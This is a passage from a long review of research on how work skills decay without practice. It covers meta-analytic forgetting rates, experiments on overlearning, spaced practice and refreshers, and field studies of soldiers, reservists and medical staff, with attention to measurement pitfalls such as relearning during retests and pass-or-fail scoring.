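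Tatel suggests that people retain real tasks better because they are more motivated to do well on them. The shape of the forgetting curve might also explain part of the difference. Suppose people forget every skill along the same power curve, keeping 78 percent of their gain after one month, 61 percent after three, 40 percent after 12 and 32 percent after 24. A line through the first two points starts at about 87 percent and falls by 8.5 points per month. A line through the last two starts at 48 percent and falls by less than one point per month. A researcher who tested one task after short gaps and another after long gaps, then fitted a line to each, would find a large early drop and a shallow slope for the second task, even though people forget both tasks along the same curve.

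The collection might contain such an imbalance. More than four fifths of the mixed results come from medical and dental tasks, and 56 percent followed gaps of more than a month. Among the speed results, which include far more laboratory tasks, 26 percent followed gaps that long. Mixed measures also have the largest starting loss of the three. These differences are a reason not to extend the shallow slope back to the first weeks or the steep one forward to the second year, though they don't prove that the advantage of real tasks is an artefact.

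### Cognitive tasks and complex tasks

Two findings from these meta-analyses seem to conflict on how fast people lose a skill like checking a mathematical proof, which is both cognitive and complex. In the 1998 paper, the average loss was larger on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), which suggests that the skill fades quickly. But Wang and Tatel both found less loss on complex tasks than on simple ones, which suggests that it fades slowly.

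However, "cognitive" and "complex" describe different properties. A cognitive task relies more on perception, reasoning or decisions than on strength and coordination. Wang and Tatel rated a task's complexity by how many distinct steps it has, how tightly the person must order and time them, and how much conditions change along the way. Memorising a list of syllables is cognitive but simple. Surgery is physical and complex, and finding a fault in an engine is complex and largely cognitive.

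Many of the cognitive tasks in the older literature involved memorising items such as syllables. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, say that research on skill decay has mostly used simple tasks such as word lists and vocabulary. The 1998 comparison may therefore largely reflect the difference between memorising arbitrary material and performing physical movements. The 1998 paper also found greater loss on continuous tasks than on step-by-step ones, the reverse of the usual finding. Arthur and colleagues attributed this to most of their continuous tasks also being cognitive.

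Wang's results fit this reading fairly well. The greatest loss occurred on tasks with moderate cognitive demands and hardly any physical ones. Tasks with high cognitive and low physical demands had an average loss of 0.35, close to the average for all tasks, while people improved by 0.23 on tasks with low cognitive and high physical demands. But greater cognitive demands were still associated with greater loss in Wang's regression, so the 1998 result isn't only about nonsense syllables. Both findings can be true if people lose the mental part of a job faster than the physical part, but retain either part better when it belongs to a larger, connected whole.

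"Better", though, depends on when the test takes place. Tatel's regressions give each task a score from one to three for its number of steps. Putting the lowest and highest scores into the equations gives these losses:

| Measure and task | Loss where the line starts | Further loss per month | Loss after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, few steps | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Accuracy, many steps | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
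| Mixed, few steps | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1.89 |
| Mixed, many steps | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.25 |

On the mixed measures, people doing the most complex tasks lose nearly 0.9 of a standard deviation almost at once and then very little. The fitted lines for the more and less complex tasks cross between six and seven months. A hospital that tested its staff after three months would find a greater loss on complex procedures than on simpler ones, 0.98 standard deviations against 0.54. After a year, it would find a greater loss on the simpler ones. The problem with fitting straight lines to a curve applies here too.

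The results are less consistent for the other two kinds of complexity. On mixed measures, Tatel found a slower monthly loss for tasks that needed tighter ordering and for tasks in changing conditions, but neither effect was statistically significant for accuracy or speed. In Wang's data, tasks that needed tighter ordering had more decay, −0.45 compared with −0.29 for the least demanding. Complexity is also hard to separate from realism, because real-world tasks averaged 1.78 on Tatel's scale for number of steps and laboratory tasks averaged 1.10. Either property, or both, could explain the slower decline.

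Arthur, Naber and colleagues suggest that complex skills may seem durable because of how they are tested. A complex task takes longer to test because the test has to cover all its parts, and a longer test gives people more time to relearn. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people returned to a command-and-control simulation after eight weeks, and their performance had fallen by only 0.11 standard deviations. The result could mean that they had retained the skill or that they relearned much of it during the test.

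Their 2025 experiment shows how much this can matter. They trained 81 students, in 27 teams of three, on a simulated rescue from a burning oil rig. The students practised for five hours over two days, both alone and as a team, in missions of up to ten minutes, and returned after an average of 73 days. Some teams did the task together straight away, while in others each member first did it alone. The teams that went straight to the joint task showed a greater loss, by 0.71 of a standard deviation. A short solo session was thus enough to hide a loss about as large as the one Tatel's line predicts for accuracy after six months. (Practising as a team first did not help people in the same way when they then worked alone.)

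Complex skills may well last longer than simple ones, perhaps because people have to process the material more deeply to learn them. But much of the evidence comes from tests that give people time to recover, so the advantage may not hold for someone who has to get a complex task right at the first attempt.

### How far a skill can be from the average

Tatel's lines are poor predictions for any one skill, even if they are right on average. I² measures the share of variation between results that reflects real differences between the studies instead of chance. After accounting for the length of the gap, it was 83 percent for accuracy, 86 percent for mixed measures and 73 percent for speed. The length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the real differences in accuracy and 5 percent of those in speed.

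The predicted accuracy loss after six months is 0.72 standard deviations. Real differences between tasks have a standard deviation of 0.65 around that prediction, on the same scale. If those differences follow a bell curve, 95 percent of tasks would fall between a loss of about two standard deviations and a gain of more than half of one, and about 13 percent would show no loss. Accounting for task type and complexity narrows this range only slightly.

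Long gaps are also scarce. Of the 493 gaps in the main analysis, nearly half were shorter than a week, only 29 were longer than six months, and 14 were longer than a year. Tatel left gaps of five and ten years out of the regressions because they would have distorted the slope. So the half-life for accuracy falls roughly where the data become scarce, and those for speed and mixed measures fall well beyond that point. For accuracy, curves fitted better than straight lines, but Tatel rejected them because they implied that people regain skill without practice at some point.

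The typical participant was a beginner who learned a task, often for the study itself, and then stopped practicing it. Tatel points out that few trainees reach the stage at which a skill becomes automatic. If theories of skill learning are right, someone who has done a job every week for ten years should lose the skill more slowly. These averages cannot confirm that, and they may overstate the loss for experienced workers.

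For purely mental skills, which Tatel excluded, the bias could be in the opposite direction. The first-week figures in the 1998 data suggest that people can lose these skills much sooner. No meta-analysis has produced a comparable monthly rate for them over gaps of years.

Measured loss probably understates actual loss for several other reasons. In 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes in the dissertation, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of these gaps lasted a week or less, so people may still have been benefiting from rest or learning during the test. But 122 of the gaps were longer, and it is hard to see how more than a week without practice would improve performance. Tatel attributes part of this to relearning, since many studies reported only an average over the whole retest and not a score for the first attempt.

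Trading speed for accuracy explains a few more cases. In 16 of the 122, the same study found a loss on the other measure, so people had become faster but less accurate, or the reverse. Instructions can have a similar effect. When experimenters scored accuracy but had told people to be fast, or both fast and accurate, the monthly loss was 0.08 greater, a difference as large as the average monthly loss. This probably reflects a change of strategy rather than faster forgetting.

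The average loss in accuracy was 0.53 in unpublished studies and 0.35 in published ones, though chance could explain the difference. Journals tend to prefer striking results, which might be expected to produce the opposite pattern. Tatel's explanation is that people who evaluate a training course would rather publish good news about how long its effects last. However, accuracy loss grew more slowly with time in the unpublished studies, so it isn't clear that including more of them would shorten the half-life.

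Finally, some participants practised during the gap. Tatel marked results where participants had a chance to use the skill, for example because medical students had access to a simulator or people had already taken a retest. Such chances reduced the monthly loss in accuracy by 0.06, most of the average rate, but made little difference to speed. Other studies probably did not report such practice, in which case their results would understate how much skill people lose when they stop completely.

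For someone who still does a task occasionally, a reduction of that size would matter more than most differences between tasks. But only 83 of the 829 accuracy results involved known chances to practise, and the people who had them may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Tatel also recorded only whether these chances existed, so the analysis cannot show how much practice people need to keep a skill.

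## Experiments on overlearning, spaced practice and refresher sessions

Meta-analyses give an average rate of skill loss, but the studies they pool differ in too many ways to show what slows the loss. Experimenters can test this more directly by changing only the training. They can give one group more practice, spread the same practice over more days, or bring people back for a refresher before the final test.

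### Practising past the first perfect performance

Researchers measure overlearning as practice beyond a criterion, usually one performance without errors. If a trainee needs six trials to reach the criterion, three more trials are 50 percent overlearning and six more are 100 percent. The extra trials must follow in the same session, because practice on a later day also benefits from spacing. Overlearning therefore differs from knowing something very well. Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues (2005) point out in *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* that almost everyone has mastered the names of the months, but few people did so by repeating them in one sitting.

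Driskell, Willis and Copper (1992), in *Effect of Overlearning on Retention*, pooled the earlier experiments and found that overlearning moderately improved retention. The benefit varied with the amount of overlearning, the type of task and how long after training people were tested. In the 11 studies of cognitive tasks, people who overlearned scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher on the later test. Driskell and Mullen (1995), in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*, report that the benefit disappears after about five or six weeks, although it fades less on physical tasks. They advise trainers to schedule more training every three to four weeks.

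The figure of five or six weeks seems to be an extrapolation for cognitive tasks. Rohrer and colleagues found that nine of the 11 studies tested people only within a week, and that none waited longer than four weeks. Two of the studies delayed the extra practice to a later day, so their results mix the benefits of overlearning and spacing.

Rohrer and colleagues then ran two experiments with longer gaps. In the first, 130 students learned which country each of ten cities is in, such as Talara in Peru. After one look at the list, one group tested themselves five times and the other 20 times, seeing the answers after each attempt. In the second, 88 students had the same total time to learn rare English words such as "cicatrix", a scar. One group had 20 words and the other had ten, so the group with ten could study each word about twice as often.

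| Material and time since learning | Recall with more practice per item | Recall with less practice per item |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, 1 week | 70% | 31% |
| Cities, 9 weeks | 24% | 17% |
| Words, 1 week | 64% | 38% |
| Words, 4 weeks | 22% | 18% |

The students who overlearned did far better after a week, but most of their advantage had disappeared by the later test. Between the two tests they lost more points than the other students, and a larger share of what they had known at one week. In the second experiment, the group with the longer list also recalled more words, 7.5 against 6.4 after one week and 3.5 against 2.2 after four. Students with a fixed amount of time therefore remembered more by learning more words less thoroughly.

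If anything, the first experiment exaggerates the benefit of overlearning. Most students in the group with less practice never completed a perfect trial, so the comparison includes the benefit of reaching that criterion as well as the benefit of practicing beyond it.

The result also conflicts with the basic ACT-R equation. With the usual decay exponent of 0.5, someone who practises k times as much can wait k² times as long before activation falls to the same level. The two groups learning cities had 21 and six trials, counting the first look at the list, a ratio of 3.5. The group with less practice recalled 31 percent after one week, so the overlearners should have fallen to that level after about 3.5², or 12, weeks, but they recalled only 24 percent after nine. Repetitions crammed into one session seem to help retention less than the equation predicts, which is consistent with its known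 difficulty in accounting for the spacing effect.

The benefit lasted longer in a trial of a physical procedure. Schendel and Hagman (1980), in *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over Prolonged Retention Intervals*, taught 38 US Army reservists to take apart and reassemble a machine gun, a task with 35 scored steps. Everyone practised until they completed one run without errors, typically in about 30 minutes. One group stopped there. Another immediately repeated the same number of runs, which took a further 15 to 20 minutes. The third group did its extra runs four weeks later. All three groups were tested eight weeks after the first session and then practised until they were perfect again.

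| Extra practice | Errors on first run at 4 weeks | Errors on first run at 8 weeks | Runs needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 6.21 | 2.43 |
| Same day | not tested | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| After 4 weeks | 5.25 | 2.67 | 1.58 |

Extra practice on the same day as the initial training reduced errors at eight weeks by 65 percent, and extra practice after four weeks reduced them by 57 percent. Chance could easily explain the difference. Schendel and Hagman acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite even, because one group had last practised eight weeks before the test and the other only four.

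The schedules differ more in how ready they keep people in the meantime. Soldiers whose refresher came after four weeks made 5.25 errors just before it, nearly as many as soldiers with no extra practice made after eight weeks. In an emergency at that point, the soldiers who had overlearned on the first day would probably have done much better.

The type of task may explain why overlearning still helped these soldiers after eight weeks but had nearly stopped helping the students by four or nine weeks. A student who forgets that Talara is in Peru can't work it out from the name, but a soldier who half remembers a step may be able to work out the rest because the parts of a gun fit together only in certain ways. The soldiers who overlearned on the first day also kept getting faster, from 190 seconds per run to 152, while making almost no errors. They may have been moving towards the automatic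 stage, in which theories of skill learning predict slower forgetting. But the groups had only 10 to 14 soldiers each, and more than half of the soldiers reported some earlier experience with the weapon.

Older experiments on physical skills also found that extra practice helps for weeks, though perhaps not for years. In a balancing experiment that Gawron describes, students with 200 percent overlearning still did better after four weeks than students with none. In another experiment, 465 men practised tracking a moving target for either one hour or eight. After two years without practice, the two groups performed equally well.

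### Spreading practice over time

How much people gain from spacing out their practice depends on the task. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect*, Donovan and Radosevich (1999) pooled 63 studies and found that people who took breaks outperformed people who practised continuously by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. They then sorted the tasks into four groups.

| Type of task | Benefit of spacing (d) |
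|---|---|
| Simple and mostly physical | 0.97 |
| Mostly mental, of average complexity | 0.42 |
| Complex and mostly physical | 0.11 |
| Complex, both mental and physical | 0.07 |

The analysis is weak evidence about retention, although its figures, taken at face value, mean that spacing barely helps with complex skills. Only 16 of its 112 results came from tests at least a day after practice, and 13 of those tests took place after just 24 hours. The breaks were also short, lasting ten minutes or less in 57 of the 88 results for which the length was known.

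Short breaks probably work partly by preventing fatigue, as on the turntable task that Ammons reexamined, where everyone who had rested did better. That would help explain why breaks of under a minute had a larger effect (0.71) than breaks of more than a day (0.16). The least rigorous studies found an average benefit of 1.22, three times that of the others.

The evidence on retention is better for words and facts. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, analysed 317 experiments in which people studied the same material at least twice and later tried to recall it. The gap between study sessions that produced the best recall was longer when the test was further away. A student with an exam next week should therefore review sooner than someone who wants to know the material next year. This fits the Bjorks' theory, in which practice adds more storage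 strength once retrieval strength has fallen.

Cepeda and colleagues also identify a flaw in some of the best-known spacing experiments. If people have to reach a perfect score in every session, those with longer gaps between sessions forget more and need more trials to get there. The experimenter then can't tell whether the wider spacing or the extra practice helped. Schendel and Hagman avoided this problem by fixing the number of extra runs in advance.

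The evidence that spacing practice helps is weaker for mental skills that involve more than recall. Cepeda and colleagues cite a 1996 review in which Moss counted the results of 120 articles. Longer gaps between practice sessions helped in more than 80 percent of the studies on verbal information and more than 80 percent of those on motor skills. For intellectual skills such as mathematical computation, only a third of the studies found a benefit and half found no effect. Such a count gives a small study that missed a real effect the same weight as a large one that ruled an effect out, so spacing may help more than the count suggests. Even so, advice about spacing based on studies of vocabulary lists may not apply to skills such as checking a derivation.

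### A complex skill after eight weeks

In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) tested spacing on a task closer to skilled mental work. They paid 192 people to learn Fleet Command, a naval warfare simulation in which a player directs ships, aircraft and submarines, chooses which sensors to use and plans attacks. Both groups trained for ten sessions of about an hour each, which one group completed in a week and the other in two weeks.

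After eight weeks without playing, participants repeated the last mission they had trained on and then attempted an unfamiliar one. They then completed four retraining sessions, the last of which used the old mission again. The maximum score was 100, and players could score below zero if they lost too many friendly or neutral forces.

| Test | Trained over two weeks | Trained over one week |
|---|---|---|
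| Old mission, end of training | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Old mission, after 8 weeks | 19.0 | 11.0 |
| Unfamiliar mission, after 8 weeks | −13.6 | −14.6 |
| Old mission, end of retraining | 23.7 | 19.2 |

The two-week group lost about 0.05 standard deviations and the one-week group about 0.25, measured against the spread of scores at the end of training. Spreading the same ten hours over an extra week prevented most of the measured loss. It made no difference on the unfamiliar mission. After retraining, the one-week group scored above its old level but still slightly below the two-week group. The naval study recommends spaced training mainly for people who may have to act without warning, since people who can retrain first gain little from it.

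Both groups lost less than the 0.4 standard deviations that Tatel's line for accuracy predicts after two months. However, each mission took 25 minutes, so relearning during the test may have hidden part of the loss. The two schedules were also fairly similar, because even the one-week group had a night's rest between training days. A more intensive course might have led to greater loss.

People's scores on the old mission on the last day before the two-month gap were a poor predictor of their scores after it, with a correlation of only 0.27. This is probably partly because a single mission is a noisy measure of skill.

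Some participants also watched a ten-minute video each week during the gap. Each video showed a piece of ineffective play, explained what was wrong with it and showed a better way. These participants did no better than the others on the old mission, but they scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on the unfamiliar one and were still ahead when they repeated it after retraining.

Watching the videos seems to have helped people understand the game well enough to handle a new situation, without keeping them in practice at the old one. This is mildly encouraging for people who supervise a tool instead of doing the work. But the videos pointed out and explained the mistakes, which a tool's output rarely does.

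### How much practice restores a skill

In the 2025 rescue simulation by Arthur and colleagues, students raised their average solo score from 4 points to 141 over five hours of training. After an average of 73 days away, they scored 86, losing 40 percent of what they had gained. They then reached 162 within one two-hour session. Teams followed the same pattern, falling from 279 points to 211 and then rising to 299. People who stayed away longer lost more, about 0.6 points for each additional day.

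The recovery is impressive, but the break may still have done harm. The students were still improving when their training ended, so with continuous practice they might have scored well above 162. They also had a guide to the task on a second screen throughout, so they didn't have to recall every rule.

Results were similar in the machine-gun trial, which used a shorter task. Soldiers with no extra practice needed an average of 2.4 runs to produce a perfect one again. A perfect run took about three minutes, so they could probably relearn the task in around ten minutes, compared with the 30 it had originally taken.

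Such quick relearning can hide how much people had lost, a problem that Ackerman and Tatel studied in *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024). They trained 150 people on four tasks and retested them after a month. Two tasks simulated air traffic control, one more realistically than the other, and two were versions of a task combining visual search with memory. Different ways of measuring and analysing the scores led to biased interpretations of decay, especially when people were relearning during the retest.

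Suppose, for example, that a trainee scores 70, 80 and 90 on the last three trials of training, and 72, 84 and 90 on the first three trials a month later. Comparing the last trial before the gap with the first one after it gives a loss of 18 points. Comparing the two averages, 80 and 82, gives a gain of two. Averaging makes the loss look smaller because it lowers the baseline of someone who was still improving and includes two trials of relearning in the later score.

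Refreshers do not always need to reproduce the whole task. Gawron describes an experiment in which people landed a simulated spacecraft after four months. Those who had rehearsed with static material had no crashes and no significant loss of skill. In another experiment, people did best on a step-by-step procedure after rehearsing only part of the task, but did best on tracking after rehearsing all of it. In a third, people initially lost less skill when the rehearsal was more relevant to the task.

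The timing of a refresher and the amount of original training also matter. In one of the experiments that Gawron reviews, trainees who returned at four weeks and again at six got more right at the end than those who stayed away for all six weeks. In the 1972 spaceflight simulation, people's grasp of the procedures declined sharply after a month, but their performance improved after one practice run and returned to full proficiency after five. Rehearsal was less useful to people who had trained more, and in one tracking experiment it made no difference to those who had originally trained for ten days.

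These experiments suggest that minutes or hours of practice can restore a skill after a few months of disuse. They can't establish the minimum practice needed to maintain a skill, because none of them compared several amounts of practice over a year or more. Tatel's finding on chances to practise can't establish that minimum either.

Arthur and colleagues give only nine examples of studies of complex skill decay published since the 1998 meta-analysis. In one, a 2014 experiment, Kluge and Frank compared four kinds of refresher in simulated process control, the work of running an industrial plant from a control room.

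Letting people decide when they need a refresher may not work well. Before the test at eight weeks, Schendel and Hagman asked the soldiers how many runs they would need to become perfect again. The average estimate was almost exactly right, but the correlation between individual soldiers' estimates and the number they needed was only 0.08. An instructor could have used the average to plan a session for the whole group, but could not have used the individual estimates to identify which soldiers needed it most.

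People may also skip refreshers that they could easily take. In the Fleet Command experiment, 76 participants could watch the weekly videos online. They were not paid for their time, but the two best scores after the break earned bonuses of $75 and $50. Only 22 watched any videos. These 22 had been more confident in their ability and more interested in mastering the game than the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they had played at the end of training.

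## Soldiers, medical staff and other workers tested after a break

The experiments on refreshers mostly involved a few dozen to a few hundred people and gaps of weeks or months. Field studies have followed larger groups. Lance and colleagues (1998) studied 1,544 airmen in eight specialties, and Army researchers had records of more than 17,000 reservists recalled in 1991. These people had learned their skills for a job rather than an experiment, but the researchers did not control what they did during the gap or who turned up for the test.

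### Which tasks soldiers forget

Gawron cites a 1975 study in which 200 soldiers took a test of basic skills right after basic training and scored 18 to 26 percent lower when they took it again six weeks later. Units can't keep retraining everyone on everything, so the US Army wanted to know which tasks soldiers forget first. *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985) describes three years of tests, each on a different military job.

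Mechanics made less than one error per task after two months without practice, although they had become much slower. They worked from technical manuals, so they had little to remember.

A group of 165 infantrymen did 18 tasks from memory. After two months they could still do some physical tasks well, but none could correctly name the vehicles they had learned to recognise, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. Over the following two months, performance declined further on most mental tasks and stayed about the same on most physical ones.

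In the third year, researchers retested about 140 howitzer crewmen on 22 tasks they had practised. The steps the soldiers got wrong were often ones that nothing in the equipment or the previous step reminded them to do. When aligning a telescope with the barrel, for instance, they had to subtract 2.3 mils (a mil is a small unit of angle) to correct for an off-centre hole in that model of gun, but they consistently forgot the correction or got it wrong. They also forgot to place an aiming post about 50 metres from the gun, a distance that probably seemed arbitrary to them.

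One task was to test a gunner's quadrant, which measures the barrel's elevation and has an arm marked in mils and a knob marked in tenths of a mil. The soldier sets one of them to zero and the other to one mil, levels the quadrant, and then swaps the settings. If the two scales agree, the quadrant stays level. Many soldiers instead set both to zero, levelled the quadrant, and then set both to one mil. The quadrant was no longer level, so they reported that it was faulty when it was not. They remembered that the test involved zeros and ones, but not that it compared the two scales.

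Rose and colleagues attribute this mistake to rote learning. Other Army research also suggests that understanding helps. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) cites an earlier study in which soldiers operating a communications network retained its complex procedures better if they understood how the network worked.

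The howitzer study is less useful for estimating how fast skills fade. Before any retraining, the soldiers passed an average of 13 of the 22 tasks on their first attempt. At three retests, about two months apart, they averaged 16, then 12, then 16. Forgetting can't explain the rise from 12 to 16. About half reported individual training on the tasks before the first retest, and about 70 percent did before the second, when scores were lowest. Some soldiers also took more than one retest, which gave them further practice.

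Soldiers who had repeated a task after getting it right generally did better at the first retest, but their advantage disappeared at the later ones. Experiments on overlearning also found that much of the benefit fades.

### Predicting forgetting from a description of the task

Rose's team turned these results into the User's Decision Aid, a questionnaire that predicts how many soldiers in a unit will still be able to do a task after up to a year without practice. A trainer answers up to ten questions about the task and adds up the points. A higher total predicts slower forgetting. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) lists the questions and the points for each answer.

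Suppose a soldier has to set up a field radio from memory. The task has eight steps in a fixed order, a time limit that nearly everyone meets, and two simple facts to remember. Mistakes are obvious in only a few of the steps.

| Question | Answer for the radio | Points | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a manual or memory aid? | No | 0 | 1 |
| How good is the aid? | Skip | – | 56 |
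| How many steps are there? | Six to ten | 12 | 25 |
| Do the steps have a set order? | All of them | 5 | 10 |
| Can soldiers tell if they are doing it right? | For a few steps | 11 | 22 |
| Is there a time limit? | Yes, fairly easy | 35 | 40 |
| How much thinking does it take? | Simple | 28 | 37 |
| How many facts must soldiers memorise? | One to three | 18 | 20 |
| How hard are the facts to remember? | Not hard | 31 | 34 |
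| How much hand skill does it take? | A little | 0 | 16 |
| Total | | 140 | |

For a score of 140, the manual predicts that 36 percent of soldiers will be able to do the task 16 weeks after they last did it correctly.

If the Army printed excellent instructions on the radio, they would score 57 points. The trainer would skip the questions about steps, the soldiers would have no facts to memorise, and the total would rise to 174. Finding a fault in the radio might instead require very complex thinking and more than eight technical facts. The last three answers, about thinking and facts, would then score zero, and the original total would fall to 63.

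The number of steps and the lack of cues both matter, but good instructions and simple mental demands can add more points to a task's score. Instructions help only if people use them. When the howitzer crews first had to service the breech, the mechanism at the rear of the barrel, only 21 percent opened the manual to the right section. The job needed both hands, and it was nearly impossible to prop the manual open where they could read it.

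The prediction of 36 percent is easy to mistake for the share of the skill that soldiers retain. But soldiers pass only if they get every step right. If they have an 88 percent chance of remembering each of the radio's eight steps, and the steps are independent, the share who pass is:

0.88⁸ = 0.36

The unit's soldiers could therefore remember, on average, 88 percent of the procedure even though only 36 percent of them pass. With the same memory for each step, 68 percent would pass a three-step task. Pass-or-fail scoring therefore penalises long tasks, which may help explain why Army studies found that longer tasks were forgotten faster, while Tatel's meta-analysis found a slower monthly decline on tasks with many steps.

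In a 1978 experiment that Gawron describes, Johnson taught people to run a conveyor painting process with 83 steps in a fixed order and 24 numerical settings. Their performance had not declined significantly after 70 days, which is another reason not to rely on the number of steps alone to predict how fast a skill fades. The process may have had more internal logic than the arbitrary parts of the howitzer drill, which would fit Gardlin and Sitterley's argument that organisation matters more than the type of task.

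In the Army's own tests, the questionnaire's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the howitzer crews' results, although its point values came from 54 infantry and basic-training tasks. A correlation that high means the questionnaire was good at ranking tasks by how quickly the skills fade. It doesn't show that the predicted percentages were accurate, especially since the crews had practised between tests.

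Some of the point values also look odd. A task that needs considerable hand skill earns 16 points, but one that needs very great skill earns only three and one that needs a little earns none. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that even 54 tasks were not ideal for estimating so many values, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Trainers have to rate a task as the Army tests it, not as soldiers would do it in combat. The result is a forecast of a group's test scores, and according to the manual, it can't predict how an individual soldier will perform.

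Skills used on the same equipment can fade at different rates. Goodwin and Dyer tested Army digital skills and found virtually no decay in sending free-text messages or using a tool that shows what is visible from a given position. They recommend concentrating refresher training on the other digital skills, which faded faster.

### Reservists called back to service

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the Army recalled part of its Individual Ready Reserve. Most of these reservists had served on active duty and no longer trained. *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM* (Evans, 1992) summarises a 1991 analysis by Robert Wisher and colleagues, who had test scores for 6,390 of the recalled soldiers.

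Scores on written tests of job knowledge fell mostly within the first six months, while scores on weapons tests fell mostly after ten months. The Army had recalled only people who had left within the past year, so the second finding depends on those who had been away for ten to twelve months. The analysis also compared people who had left at different times instead of following the same soldiers over time.

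Soldiers' scores on an earlier test of job skills best predicted how much they had lost. Scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a general aptitude test, predicted losses on the written tests but not on the weapons tests. Soldiers in infantry, maintenance and supply jobs had lost less than those in armour and combat engineering.

Soldiers' ratings of their skill were a good guide to their performance, unlike the machine-gunners' estimates of how much practice they would need. But most of the recalled soldiers filled in the questionnaire shortly before they left the training station, when many would already have seen how well they did, which made rating their skill much easier than it would be after months away. *Skill Deterioration and Retraining Needs of Navy Individual Ready Reservists* used mailed questionnaires to estimate skill loss in 16 Navy jobs. Without a test, Hall and Willis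 could not tell whether a sailor had lost skill or only confidence.

Evans observed one company of 241 recalled infantrymen during refresher training and found little apparent decay in their basic skills. They did worse on a fitness test, but it was taken under less than ideal conditions. Soldiers who had come straight from active units performed better, as did those who had practised a particular task more recently or more often. The number of months in the reserve was generally unrelated to performance. However, the scores came from exercises during refresher training, so some soldiers may have recovered skills before or during the test.

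In 1993, the Army ran an exercise that included people who had been away much longer. Wisher and colleagues studied volunteers who had left between seven months and more than ten years earlier, focusing on the combat engineers. The engineers took a written test, had five days of retraining, and then took the test again. Instructors also tested them on 18 practical tasks, immediately after teaching each one.

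Time away did not systematically affect their written scores before retraining, how much those scores improved, or their practical results. People who had been away for more than four years did about as well as those who had left within the past two.

The volunteers may still have forgotten some of what they knew. All of them had been away for at least seven months, and in the 1991 data, most of the loss in job knowledge had occurred by then. The two findings are consistent if knowledge falls quickly at first and then levels off. That pattern would also fit a power curve better than a straight line. But the evidence is not strong, because the analysis covered only 76 engineers, and people who still remembered their old job may have been more likely to volunteer.

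The retraining results varied much more with aptitude. Wisher and colleagues counted engineers as proficient if they scored at least 70 percent on a written test. After five days, 93 percent of the engineers in the upper half of the aptitude range were proficient, compared with 47 percent of the others. The Army had planned to recall the most recent leavers first. Wisher and colleagues recommended that it also consider aptitude and previous service, and extend the period to three years.

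### Why medical studies seem to disagree

Medical staff also learn emergency procedures they may not use for a long time. In a 2014 study by de Ruijter and colleagues that Tatel cites, only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after their first certification. But Boet and colleagues (2011) found that skills people learned in one simulator session lasted at least a year.

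The difference in time could explain part of the contrast, but probably not all of it. Tatel's line for accuracy on medical and dental tasks predicts a loss of about 1.5 standard deviations after two years. If 90 percent of students pass at first and their scores follow a bell curve, an average loss of that size would still leave about 42 percent passing. For only 5 percent to pass, the average would have to fall by about 2.9 standard deviations.

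Scoring may be another reason that studies report different amounts of retention. If a test has 15 essential actions and students have an 82 percent chance of getting each one right, only 5 percent will get all 15 right. A researcher who reported the average number of correct actions would call these students' retention fairly good, while one who reported the pass rate would say it had collapsed. For a hospital, the better measure depends on whether a missed action is fatal or a colleague can point it out.

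A first-aid certificate also covers many situations, from bleeding to choking, while a simulator session can concentrate on a few actions and give feedback on each. After training, someone who works with patients practises parts of many emergency procedures every week, while a student in lectures may practise none of them. Given these differences, both results could be right, so neither gives a general half-life for medical skills.

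Unlike the longer follow-ups, some studies measure only whether people who do a procedure more often are better at it. Tatel cites a study of practising physicians in which proficiency and exposure correlated at 0.60. Practice may maintain skill, but colleagues may also send more cases to the better doctors. Hospitals that perform a procedure more often also tend to provide better care, and patients may choose them for that reason.

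Self-reports are also limited evidence of skill loss. Surgical trainees who return from a period of research feel that their technical skills have slipped, and their supervisors agree. Military physicians who return from deployment report less confidence in procedures they seldom performed while away (the correlation between exposure and confidence was 0.64). Supervisors' opinions are better evidence than confidence alone, but supervisors know who has been away, which may bias their judgment.

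### What else can look like skill decay

Records of people's normal work avoid the artificial conditions of a test. Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014) studied surgeons after days away from operating, and Dinerstein and colleagues (2022) studied teachers after time out of work. Hanushek and colleagues (2025) instead related adults' literacy and numeracy to how much they used those skills. Such studies can cover breaks that experimenters would not be allowed to impose, but a worse result after a break may have causes other than lost skill.

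The work can change during a break. A surgeon returning from a week away may face a backlog of urgent cases, so more patients could die even if the surgeon's skill is intact. Comparing surgeons with themselves at other times removes permanent differences between surgeons, but not differences between the patients they treat at different times. The same problem can affect before-and-after comparisons of endoscopists who use AI. A returning teacher may get a more difficult class or a new curriculum. In a resuscitation test, an examiner might mark someone down for correctly following guidelines that have since changed.

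People also don't take breaks at random. A teacher may be out of work because schools preferred other applicants, and might have had weaker results even without the break. The teacher's earlier results would help, but not if they were already declining. With literacy and numeracy, it is hard to tell whether low use causes decline or results from it, because someone who begins to struggle with numbers may avoid using them.

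Selection can also hide decay. Suppose soldiers' average score falls from 80 to 60 over four years, but only the half who remember the most volunteer for a retest, and they average 70. The researchers would find an average loss of 10 points instead of 20. This could have happened among the combat engineers. The Army's decision to recall only recent leavers in 1991 also excluded the people likely to have forgotten most.

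Age matters more as the break gets longer. Tatel cites evidence that motorcyclists who return after a break perform worse than people who ride continually. A rider who stopped at 30 and returned at 65 is also 35 years older, which could affect their eyesight and reaction time whether or not they had kept riding. A fair comparison needs regular riders of the same age, like the older comparison group in Ammons's turntable experiment.

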